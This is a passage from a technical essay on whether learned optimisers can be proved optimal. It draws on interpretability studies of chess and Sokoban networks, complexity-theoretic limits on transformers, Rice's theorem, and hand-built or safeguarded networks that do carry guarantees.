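A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its middle layers to see which move each layer would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer produced the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one. Reducing the weight given to the opponent's threats recovered the winning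 move in 71.7% of these puzzles, but also made the network fail some puzzles that it had previously solved.

The training objective did not cause these mistakes, because the search that generates Leela's training targets put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move when the researchers ran it on these puzzles. Leela is a real network with the same fault as the driving network imagined in the first section, whose outer layers overwrite a correct route. A proof that Leela's look-ahead is correct would therefore not prove that it plays the correct move.

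### Gradient descent in a single pass

The third line of evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer can pick up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Its attention layers update an item in the input by adding up information from the other items, giving more influence to those that match it best. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can learn in context by taking a step of gradient descent.

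Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks what goes with 3. One approach is to fit y = wx by minimising

L(w) = ¼·[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²].

At w = 0 the slope is −5, so a gradient step of size 0.2 gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. The attention layer can reach the same prediction without computing w. It multiplies the query, 3, by each example's first number and by 0.1 (the step size divided by the number of examples), which gives weights of 0.3 and 0.6. The weighted sum of the second numbers is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3. The best value of w is 2, which predicts 6, so this step goes only halfway.

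This equivalence holds for simplified "linear" attention, which leaves out a normalising step that ordinary transformers use. When von Oswald and colleagues trained one such layer on random problems of this type, its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step. A second paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), reports evidence of a similar process in deeper transformers trained to predict the next item in synthetic sequences, including some with ordinary attention.

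Researchers dispute how far this carries over to language models. The 2022 paper suggests that these models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but that its findings probably explain only a limited part of a complex process. Both papers' experiments used numbers generated by known equations, which are much simpler than text. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, even in a one-layer model, training does not generally produce a plain gradient step, though it does under a certain condition on the data. Whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal is unresolved, according to the 2025 Sokoban paper.

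### Search or a bundle of heuristics?

Perhaps these networks contain many rules of thumb that together only look like planning. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and no general method. The chess evidence is compatible with this explanation. The part of Leela that matters most for look-ahead responds to particular patterns of squares, and especially to positions that lead to checkmate. Cruz could not tell whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner and colleagues also selected puzzles likely to need look-ahead, so their results provide little evidence about how Leela handles ordinary positions.

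The Sokoban evidence is harder to explain as a set of unrelated rules. The same few kernels extend plans everywhere on the board and remove those that hit a wall, even on boards larger than any in training. The network uses crude heuristics to choose between plans, but the most plausible reading is that it really does construct and revise them.

A proof depends little on which label is right. A* also relies on a heuristic, and it is guaranteed to find an optimal solution only because that heuristic meets an exact condition.

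### From a mechanism to a proof

The Sokoban account suggests possible steps for a proof. One possible invariant is that every stored plan consists of legal pushes. This would hold if the negative numbers at a wall always outweighed the positive ones from the extension kernels. The weights are known, so one can state this condition precisely. A proof would have to establish it for every arrangement of walls and boxes, and for every set of values the channels can reach. The experiments tested only a sample of levels, and in the short-term channels the edit that should have prevented backtracking failed about half the time.

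The network's choice of route would be optimal if plans spread from a box by exactly one square per update in every direction, never faded, and always started from scratch. The first plan to reach the target would then use the fewest pushes, because a shorter route would have arrived earlier. The real network meets none of these conditions, because it favours straight lines over turns, its signals fade, and a plan left over from earlier steps can give a longer route a head start. Nobody has worked out for which levels the first plan to arrive still uses the fewest pushes.

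Even that theorem would cover only a single box, and it would ignore whether the player can reach the correct side of the box. The quickest solution to a whole level also depends on the order in which the player moves the four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. They also report that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for reasons unrelated to which plan is best. They found nothing in the network that could serve as a lower bound on the number of steps in solutions it never tried.

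## Why can a learned optimiser not in general be proved optimal?

Several general arguments suggest that most learned optimisers, not only the Sokoban network, cannot be proved optimal. The weaker arguments show only that the usual methods of proof fail, while the stronger ones show that the network cannot be optimal on every input, so no proof of its optimality can exist.

### Training rewards good averages

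A* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost path if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose a network is trained to supply that heuristic by minimising squared error, and it cannot distinguish two positions whose true remaining costs are 3 and 5. Predicting 4 for both gives a total loss of 1 + 1 = 2, while predicting 3 gives 0 + 4 = 4. Training therefore favours 4, which overestimates the first cost, so the proof no longer applies. A loss that penalises overestimates more heavily would make them rarer, but gradient descent could still increase the error on one example to reduce it on another, and none of its steps checks that a condition holds for every input.

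Testing can't make up for this. Suppose a network passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So we can be 95% confident that the network fails on less than about 0.03% of problems from the test distribution. If the six driving times in the van example are whole minutes from 1 to 60, there are 60⁶ (about 47 billion) possible problems. When all of them are equally likely, a failure rate of 0.03% means failing on about 14 million problems. The test result also puts no limit on how bad the worst answers are.

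The test distribution can also be easier than the real task. The reason involves two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and coNP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, "Is there a route of at most 17 minutes?" is in NP because the route itself is the proof. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if every question in NP can be translated into it efficiently.

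Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, trained a network to decide whether the results of one database query are always contained in the results of another. This problem is NP-hard, and exact solvers can take exponential time, so the researchers solved a small set of cases and made 99 variants of each, using rewrites that leave the answer unchanged. The network scored 94.2% on 500,000 new cases made in the same way. It did worse on the complete set of 537,477,120 small cases, where answering "no" every time scores above 90%, and worse still on a balanced set of larger cases.

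They also proved that every fast generator of labelled examples for an NP-hard problem misses part of that problem, unless NP = coNP, which few computer scientists believe. The same reasoning applies to delivery routes. Suppose a fast program could generate every possible delivery problem together with its shortest time. The random numbers it used for a given problem would prove the answer, because anyone could rerun the program with them and get the same problem and time. Every delivery problem would therefore have a short certificate of optimality, and NP would equal coNP. Networks that learn from rewards need no labels, so this limit does not apply to them, but a reward for shorter routes does not show how far each route is from the shortest.

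Good weights can be hard to find even when theory describes what they should achieve. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, studied a simplified one-layer transformer that predicts the last symbol of a random binary sequence from other sequences with the same statistics. They derived a formula for the lowest point of the loss, but it gives products of weights, not the weights themselves. For sequences of 11 symbols, the formula fixes 660 of these products, and the transformer has 121 weights to produce them. Finding weights that match the formula is NP-hard in general.

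### No separate part to prove things about

The proof that A* is optimal needs only one fact about the heuristic, which Pereira and colleagues establish without looking at the rest of the algorithm. Branch and bound also separates the objective, the search procedure and the rule for discarding options.

Some learned procedures keep this separation. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes explicit rules for solving puzzles, and a program checks that the rules can never run forever. One set of rules plays peg solitaire, where each jump removes a peg and the goal is to leave one. Four rules form a loop: choose a peg, choose where it lands, jump, and end the move. A counter holds the number of pegs minus two. The jump lowers it by one and the other three rules don't change it, so a board with 32 pegs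 allows at most 30 rounds of the loop. A fifth rule makes the final jump.

This proves that the procedure stops, which is much weaker than proving that it finds the shortest solution. It is still a proof about a learned procedure, and it was possible because the counter is a distinct quantity that the rules change in known ways.

Training a network by gradient descent doesn't normally produce such parts. In the Sokoban network, the numbers in the path channels represent the plans, and their strength also determines which plan the network chooses. A lemma that the network never discards the shortest route would have to cover the kernels that extend plans, the negative numbers from walls, the suppression between channels and whatever remains in memory from earlier moves.

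People have found weights mixed in this way in the networks they have studied, but no theorem requires it. Even when the weights are mixed, a proof may still be possible if it treats the whole network as one long formula, though it would not be short and modular like the proofs for classical algorithms.

### Optimality concerns routes the network never considers

A van with 20 customers has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible routes. A network that builds its route one customer at a time scores 20 candidates for the first stop, 19 for the second and so on, 210 in total. The network may still return the shortest route, but a proof must show that none of the 1.2 × 10¹⁸ routes is shorter, which requires a lower bound on their lengths. If the network doesn't compute this bound, whoever writes the proof must supply one that holds for every problem in the stated set.

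The three-customer van example shows how exact the network's behaviour has to be. With the original driving times, the best route is depot, A, B, C, depot, at 17 minutes. The road between A and C, which this route doesn't use, takes 7 minutes. The route depot, A, C, B, depot takes 14 minutes plus the time on that road, so it becomes the best route if the time on the road falls below 3 minutes. An optimal network has to change its answer at exactly that point.

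Training will rarely put the switch in exactly the right place. If a network switches at 2.98 minutes, it returns a 17-minute route when the road takes 2.99 minutes, although the best route takes 16.99. The claim of exact optimality is then false, even though the gap is never more than 0.02 minutes. For networks with real-valued inputs, a small positive ε is therefore a more realistic target than ε = 0.

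### What a single pass can compute

A network with fixed depth does a limited amount of work before it answers, and if a widely held conjecture is true, this is provably too little for some problems. The argument uses two more classes of problems, P and TC⁰. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold.

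Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers in a single pass and works with numbers whose length grows logarithmically with the input length. An attention layer mostly computes weighted sums over the input, and a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can add many short numbers. A 30-layer transformer can therefore be simulated by a circuit whose depth is the same for 10 customers as for 10,000. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precise arithmetic than anyone uses in practice.

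Linear programming is P-complete, meaning it is in P and every problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If a single pass could solve every linear programme exactly, shallow circuits could solve every problem in P, and TC⁰ would equal P. Most researchers think the two classes differ, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) lists the question as open. Merrill and Sabharwal include systems of linear equations among their examples, but linear programming is the safer example because *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) places solving linear equations among the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly.

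The limit applies only to large enough inputs, so a transformer may solve every linear programme up to some size, and adding layers raises that size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that for the simpler task of checking whether two points in a graph are connected, the manageable input length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Adding layers isn't known to help this much with linear programming. Even if the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, or a power of that logarithm, a transformer cannot solve P-complete problems unless P equals NC, the class of problems that many parallel processors can solve very quickly. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers that reuse their layers this often, and have blank extra tokens to work with, can solve exactly the problems in NC.

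### Worst-case limits and average performance

A network can fail in the worst case and still be right on nearly all inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what fraction of random inputs a shallow circuit can get right. For some tasks, no shallow circuit solves every input, but some shallow circuit solves all but a vanishing fraction. For other tasks, shallow circuits do no better than guessing.

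The researchers tested a task of the second kind with small transformers, most of them with four layers. Each item in the input list is one of a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and the answer is their combined effect. A standard conjecture implies that on long lists a single pass does hardly better than guessing. Transformers trained to write down the running result after each item were right at every length tested, from 8 to 128 items. When the researchers erased those intermediate results, accuracy fell to the guessing rate of 1 in 60.

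Linear programming is P-complete, so if TC⁰ and P differ, no single-pass transformer can be proved exact on linear programmes of every size. This is a worst-case result, so a network could still solve almost every linear programme a power company meets.

### How longer reasoning lifts the limit

Most language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model takes each new token back in as input, so writing t tokens gives it t passes, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, by writing t tokens. Each token records one step. The transformer reads the tape at the current position by using attention to find the last token that recorded a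 write there.

How much this helps depends on the number of tokens. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer still cannot solve P-complete problems, unless P equals a smaller class, which most researchers doubt. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These include linear programming, so a transformer with the right weights would solve every linear programme correctly.

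Training might never find such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal construct theirs by hand, for a slightly modified transformer. The number of steps can also become very large. Their construction for connectivity in one-way networks takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length, so an input of 1,000 tokens could need about a million. If a transformer correctly wrote out every step of a proved algorithm, the algorithm's guarantee would apply to it too, but someone would first have to prove that it never makes a mistake.

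### NP-hard problems

Longer reasoning doesn't help enough with delivery routing, which is NP-hard. The relevant class is P/poly, which contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. Each input size can have its own circuit, no matter how hard that circuit is to find. This fits a family of trained networks well, since a firm could spend years training one network for 50 customers and another for 100. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers with polynomially many reasoning steps can compute everything in P/poly.

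If networks of polynomial size could always return a shortest route, for any number of customers, then every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits (NP ⊆ P/poly). Complexity theorists widely believe that this is false. If they are right, any such family of networks must return a route that isn't the shortest on some large problems, however well it is trained.

Drexler and colleagues prove a related limit for their rule-based procedures. A procedure that picks every move without trying alternatives cannot solve all the solvable tasks in an NP-hard class unless P = NP, even if the solutions need not be the shortest. Their procedures also cannot solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle at every size, whether or not P = NP, because the number of moves they can make grows only polynomially. The shortest solution with 30 disks takes more than a billion moves, and the number doubles with each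 further disk.

Hand-written algorithms face the same barrier. Branch and bound is exact because it runs for as long as the problem requires, which can mean exploring billions of nodes, whereas a network with a fixed budget must output an answer when the budget runs out. Accepting a small optimality gap avoids the difficulty for some problems, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that for others, even finding an approximate solution is known to be hard.

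### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the broadest impossibility result in 1951. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Always returns a shortest route" is such a property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a routing program is optimal. Take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new routing program that first runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then finds the shortest route by comparing every possible route. The new program is optimal if *a* stops on *i*, and otherwise it never returns a route. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether *a* stops on *i*, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program and input.

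The theorem is about a single method that works for all programs. It does not rule out proving important things about particular AI systems, though some writers take it that way. It covers hand-written programs as much as learned ones, and it did not prevent Hart and colleagues from proving that A* is optimal. Whether one fixed network meets one fixed specification has a yes-or-no answer, so an algorithm that gives the right answer exists, but it is difficult to find out which answer is right.

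A finite network with finite inputs can be tested for optimality by checking every input. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) notes that an ordinary network always finishes its computation. If its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2^L inputs and check each output. With whole-minute times, the three-customer van has 47 billion problems with three routes each. A computer that checks a million problems per second would finish in about 13 hours, and the completed check would prove whether the network is optimal.

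The question remains decidable in principle, but the number of problems quickly becomes too large for anyone to enumerate. With 20 customers there are 210 driving times. If each is a whole number of minutes up to 60, this gives about 10³⁷³ different problems, each with 1.2 × 10¹⁸ routes. Even the van's six driving times give about 6 × 10⁵⁷ problems if they are stored as 32-bit numbers instead of whole minutes.

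Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though potentially intractable. But he argues that a generally intelligent system could rewrite itself into any finite configuration, and that no algorithm can certify a property across all of them. This is a serious point about systems that modify themselves, but it has little force against a routing network with frozen weights, because a proof has to cover only the network in use. A retrained version would need a new proof.

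Undecidability returns when nothing limits the length of the input or the computation. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied an idealised class of transformers that read inputs of any length. No algorithm can decide, for every transformer in the class, whether it accepts at least one input. This remains true with logarithmic precision. The question becomes decidable, though still very hard, if the input's length is limited or the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits.

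Unlimited generation has the same effect. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, transformers with no limit on the number of tokens they generate can simulate any Turing machine, so questions about their answers include the halting problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Melo and colleagues, applies this to language models that run until they produce an end-of-text token. Developers already limit the number of tokens, which guarantees that the model stops. But an agent program that calls the model in a loop is not guaranteed to stop unless the loop also has a limit.

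### What a proof for one network can look like

None of these results prevents a particular network from having a proof. Consider a network that receives the times a and b of two routes and outputs

a − relu(a − b).

If a is larger than b, the output is a − (a − b) = b. Otherwise the ReLU returns zero and the output is a. These two cases prove that the network computes the time of the quicker route for every pair of real numbers.

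Trained weights would probably be slightly off. Suppose the network had learned a − 0.999·relu(a − b). When a is larger than b, the output is too high by 0.001·(a − b), and otherwise it is exact. If both times lie between 1 and 60 minutes, the error is at most 0.059 minutes. So a network with imperfect weights can still have a worst-case guarantee if someone can trace their effect through the whole network, which is easy with one ReLU but much harder with millions.

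Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from components and operations with proved properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to prove something about it afterwards. Some learned optimisers have guarantees because their designers restricted what training could change.

### Impossible, intractable or not yet done

People who say that learned optimisers can't be proved optimal may mean quite different things, and only some of the obstacles are permanent.

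| Goal | Status | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm that decides optimality for every program | Impossible | Methods for networks that always stop |
| A worst-case guarantee from a random sample of tests | Impossible, unless the sample covers every input | A proof about the untested inputs |
| A single-pass transformer that is exact on linear programmes of every size | Impossible if TC⁰ ≠ P | A size limit, or longer reasoning |
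| Polynomial-size networks that find shortest routes at every size | Impossible if NP ⊄ P/poly | A size limit, or an accepted gap where approximation is feasible |
| Checking every whole-minute problem with 20 customers | Possible in principle, intractable by enumeration | A proof that covers many problems at once |
| A bound on how far the Sokoban network's solutions on 10 × 10 boards are from the shortest | Not yet done | A better account of its mechanism, or a stronger verifier |

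The two conditional entries concern networks at every size, so they leave open whether a given network for 20 customers is optimal on all the problems its users care about. It might be, and there might be a proof of manageable length that nobody has found.

Further inspection might not settle such a case. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain planted flaws that no efficient inspection would find. A network that nobody has tampered with may be much easier to analyse, but its developers would have to show this for that particular network.

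## Which learned optimisers do have guarantees?

Despite these limits, researchers have proved guarantees for several kinds of optimising network. Some theorems cover networks with hand-chosen weights. Others describe what training produces in very simple settings, or cover systems in which a classical algorithm does part of the computation.

### Networks built by hand

In the knapsack problem, each item has a size and a profit, and the task is to pick items that fit into a bag and have the highest total profit. The problem is NP-hard. *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks* (Hertrich and Skutella, 2020) specifies the weights of a network that always computes the highest profit exactly.

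The network carries out a classical method called dynamic programming. Let the bag have capacity 1, and let f(p, i) be the smallest total size at which a selection from the first i items reaches a profit of at least p. Item i has profit pᵢ and size sᵢ, and one can either leave it out or pack it:

f(p, i) = min{ f(p, i − 1), f(p − pᵢ, i − 1) + sᵢ }

Suppose there are three items with profits 2, 3 and 1 and sizes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. With only the first two items, reaching a profit of 4 requires packing both, but their total size of 1.1 is too large. Packing the second and third items gives a profit of 4 at size 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which fits. No selection that fits reaches 5, so the maximum profit is 4.

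A ReLU network can add numbers, and it can take the smaller of two with a single ReLU, as in the previous section's two-route example. But the item's profit determines which entry f(p − pᵢ, i − 1) is needed, and that profit is an input, while the network's connections are fixed. Hertrich and Skutella therefore connect every entry that might be needed and add units that switch off all but the right one, which works because profits are whole numbers. The network has four layers and runs once per item. Its width, the number of units in its largest layer, grows with the square of an upper limit on the total profit.

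They also built a network that rounds the profits and always reaches at least 1 − ε times the best profit. For n items, its width grows as n⁴/ε², which is 10¹⁰ for 100 items and a tolerance of 10%. The same approach gives a network that finds the shortest round trip through n stops exactly, but its size grows slightly faster than n²2ⁿ, which is about 420 million for 20 stops.

These networks output only the value of the best solution. No plain ReLU network can output the best selection for every input, because its output changes continuously with its input, while the best selection can change abruptly when one profit changes slightly. The user can still recover the items by working backwards through the stored values of f.

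Maximum flow is the problem of sending as much as possible from one point to another through pipes of limited capacity. Its best solution can vary continuously with the capacities, but the standard algorithms use if-statements to choose the next path, so a tiny change in one capacity can completely change the flow they have built so far. *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation* (Hertrich and Sering, 2021) therefore introduces an algorithm that uses only weighted sums and maxima, and turns it into a network. For a fixed layout with n nodes and m pipes, the network returns a maximum flow for any real-valued capacities. Its size and depth both grow as m²n². Maximum flow is P-complete, like linear programming, so a much shallower network of polynomial size is unlikely to exist.

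Both results show that weights with a guarantee exist, but they give no reason to expect that training will find them. Hertrich and Skutella also trained networks to imitate one step of the knapsack method, widening each network until its mean squared error fell to 0.005. The trained networks were close to the exact method but did not match it, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### What training produces on linear regression

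An attention layer can make predictions by taking a step of gradient descent. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that, for a single layer of linear attention, such a step gives the lowest possible training loss.

In their setting, each input contains n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x_q. A hidden vector w*, different for each input, determines the answers through yᵢ = w*·xᵢ, and the network has to predict w*·x_q. Both w* and the xᵢ come from normal distributions. For any candidate w, the error on the examples is

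R(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The gradient of R at w = 0 is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the gradient by one step size. *Preconditioned* gradient descent multiplies it by a matrix A, which can make the step longer in some directions than in others. A single step from zero gives

w₁ = A · (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

and so, for a symmetric A, the prediction is

w₁·x_q = (1/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·A x_q).

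A linear attention layer can compute exactly this sum in the way described earlier, with the matrix A in place of the step size. The theorem gives the A that minimises the average loss over all inputs.

The best A is easy to find when x and w are single numbers and A is just a step size a. Let S be the average of the xᵢ². Because yᵢ = w*xᵢ, the step gives w₁ = aSw*, and the prediction is wrong by (aS − 1)w*x_q. The best a therefore minimises the average of (aS − 1)², which gives a = E[S]/E[S²], where E denotes an average over inputs. If the xᵢ have variance 1, then E[S] = 1 and E[S²] = 1 + 2/n, so a = n/(n + 2). With few examples, S varies a lot from one input to the next, so the best layer takes a shorter step.

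A layer with the lowest possible training loss is optimal only among layers of its own kind, and it can still give wrong answers. In the earlier example, the input contained the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. With n = 2, the best step size is ½ and the gradient at zero is −5, so the layer computes w₁ = 2.5 and predicts 7.5 instead of 6. On average, its squared error is 2/(n + 2) times that of always predicting zero, which is half for two examples and about 2% for a hundred. An ordinary least-squares solver would solve all of these problems exactly.

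Whether training reaches these weights is a separate question. Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that it does for the one-layer model. Less is known about deeper models. Ahn and colleagues proved that some weights carrying out several preconditioned steps are stationary points of the training loss, which are not necessarily its lowest points. Their experiments with three layers agreed with the theory.

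These proofs depend on conveniently structured data. In the regression setting, the formula for the optimum contains so many zeros that the weights can be worked out one at a time. Ding and colleagues studied a transformer that predicts sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They found that this dependence makes those zero terms nonzero, which causes the NP-hardness described in the previous section. For some longer sequences, no weights match the formula. In their tests on sequences with three possible symbols, a one-layer model predicted 55% of final symbols correctly and a three-layer model predicted 98%, but no theorem shows that the three-layer model's weights are optimal.

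### A trained network that has to run Bellman–Ford

The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes the shortest distance from a starting point to every node of a graph. It stores a distance d(v) for each node v, initially zero at the start and a very large number everywhere else. In each round, every node looks at its neighbours u and at itself, and updates

d(v) ← min over u of [d(u) + length(u, v)],

where length(v, v) is zero. After K rounds, the distance is right for every node whose shortest path uses at most K roads.

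*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with a similar structure. Each node takes the minimum over messages from its neighbours, and small trained networks process the numbers before and after the minimum. The paper proves that if such a network does well enough on a few tiny graphs while using few non-zero weights, it approximately runs Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size.

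A simple case shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose the network outputs ae + b for a single road of length e, where a and b depend on its weights. If the output is right for e = 1 and e = 2, then a = 1 and b = 0, so it is right for every length. ReLUs add a few more cases to rule out. For a network with only five weights, eight graphs of one or two roads are enough. If every output on them is within ε/20 of the right value, then one round on any graph is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± ε, plus or minus ε.

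A larger network could fit the tiny graphs in many other ways. To prevent this, the training loss adds a penalty η for every non-zero weight to the average error. The proof then has three steps:

1. Let the network have L layers, each containing trained networks that are m layers deep. It can run K rounds of Bellman–Ford exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero weights, and the training graphs are chosen so that no network with fewer can be accurate. The lowest possible loss is therefore η(mL + mK + K).
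2. If a network's loss is within ε of this minimum, and ε is smaller than η, the network cannot contain even one extra non-zero weight. With so few weights, each round reduces to multiplying road lengths by one number, taking the minimum, and multiplying the result by another number.
3. The training graphs force these numbers to be close to values that reproduce Bellman–Ford. Every output is then within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the right value, where M is the number of nodes that count towards the training error.

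In the theorems described in the first section, zero training loss fixed a network's behaviour only on the training examples. In Nerem and colleagues' work, a low loss also constrains the network's behaviour on other inputs, because very few functions can achieve it under their architecture and penalty. The lowest possible loss is known in advance, so anyone can compute a trained network's loss and check whether the guarantee applies.

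The theorem does not show that gradient descent will reach such a low loss. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values rather than the number of non-zero weights, because the latter has no slope for gradient descent to follow. A two-layer network trained this way did reach a loss low enough for the theorem to apply. Its error on 200 new graphs with up to 200 nodes was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty.

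Longer paths require running the network several times, and the errors can build up. If one run is accurate to within 1%, the result after ten runs is guaranteed only to within about 10%. In practice the errors grew much less. After three runs on graphs with 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.4% with the penalty and 9.5% without it.

Of these results, this is the closest to a proof that training produced an exact solver. But the researchers chose an architecture that resembles Bellman–Ford and training graphs that made the proof work, and the algorithm the network learned was already known.

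### A solver inside a language model

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, took a more direct approach and built a solver into a language model. In each Mesa layer, learned weights turn every token of text into three vectors: a key k, a value v and a query q. At position t, the layer looks for the matrix Φ that best predicts the values so far from their keys. The objective it minimises is

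½ Σ ζₛ ‖vₛ − Φkₛ‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ),

where the sum runs over all tokens s up to t. The weights ζₛ lie between 0 and 1 and can shrink as tokens recede into the past. The version used in the experiments also multiplies each term by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for that token. Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and the last term penalises large entries in Φ. The layer then outputs Φq for the current query.

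This objective is convex and has exactly one minimum. If all the quantities are single numbers, setting the derivative to zero gives

φ = Σ ζₛkₛvₛ / (Σ ζₛkₛ² + λ).

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with ζ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is 10/5.1, or about 1.96, so the layer outputs 5.88 for the query 3. This is the exact optimum of the stated objective, and it differs from 6 only because the objective includes the penalty.

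With matrices, the layer has to solve a system of linear equations for every token. It uses the conjugate gradient method, a classical algorithm that approaches the solution step by step, and most of the experiments ran it for 30 steps. According to a textbook bound, the error after j steps is at most

2 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ʲ

times the initial error, where κ measures how unevenly the objective curves in different directions. If κ is 100, 30 steps leave less than 0.5% of the initial error. If κ is 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. von Oswald and colleagues found that κ grew with the length of the text in one or two of the solvers in each layer, so a fixed number of steps does not give the same accuracy everywhere.

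They also tried stopping each solver once its error fell below a set tolerance. The model performed as well as before with only about 9 steps on average. A rule like this can be checked for each token by putting the solver's answer back into the equations and measuring how far they are from holding.

The guarantee covers only the regression problem inside each layer. Training determines the keys, values and queries, and therefore which problem the solver receives. Ordinary trained layers then process the result, so even a perfect solution may lead to the wrong next word. The version with a billion weights matched a comparable transformer's average accuracy in predicting text of the training length, but it scored 42% on tests of recalling information from the text, while the transformer scored 52%.

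### Learned steps with a classical fallback

A learned update rule improves a solution step by step, with a network proposing some or all of each step. Without further restrictions, a bad proposal can undo all the progress so far. Heaton and colleagues, among others, have prevented this with a safeguard that falls back on a classical algorithm. For a smooth convex function, a simple safeguard works as follows:

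1. Record the size of the slope at the starting point.
2. Let the network propose the next point, and compute the slope there.
3. If the new slope is at most 0.9 times the recorded one, accept the proposal and record its slope.
4. Otherwise, reject it and take a gradient descent step from the current point.

For example, let f(x) = x²/2, so that the slope at x is x, and let a gradient step halve x. The search starts at 8. If the network proposes 1, the safeguard accepts it, because 1 is less than 0.9 × 8. If the network then proposes −5, the safeguard rejects it and takes a gradient step from 1 to 0.5 instead.

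The proof that the method converges has two cases. If the safeguard accepts infinitely many proposals, the slope tends to zero, because each accepted proposal reduces the recorded slope by at least 10% and the gradient steps in between never increase the slope. If it accepts only finitely many, every step after the last accepted proposal is a gradient step, and gradient descent converges from any starting point. For a convex function, the gap between the current value and the optimal value is at most the slope times the distance to an optimal point. So in both cases the value approaches the optimum, as long as the points stay in a bounded region.

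The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it would hold even if the network proposed random points. However, it shows only that the method eventually converges. Sambharya and Stellato (2025), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, point out that existing safeguards do not bound the error after a fixed number of steps, which matters when time is limited.

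A stricter test can provide such a bound in some cases. Suppose the method accepts a proposal only if its value is at least as low as that of a gradient step from the same point. If the function curves upwards by at least α everywhere, every step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − α/L, as in ordinary gradient descent. However, the method has to compute both steps every time, and the proved rate is no better than that of gradient descent alone.

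Song, Lin and Xu (2025), in *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent*, studied Math-L2O, which restricts the network instead of checking its proposals. The network chooses only a step size for each coordinate:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (1/β) · P ⊙ ∇f(xₜ).

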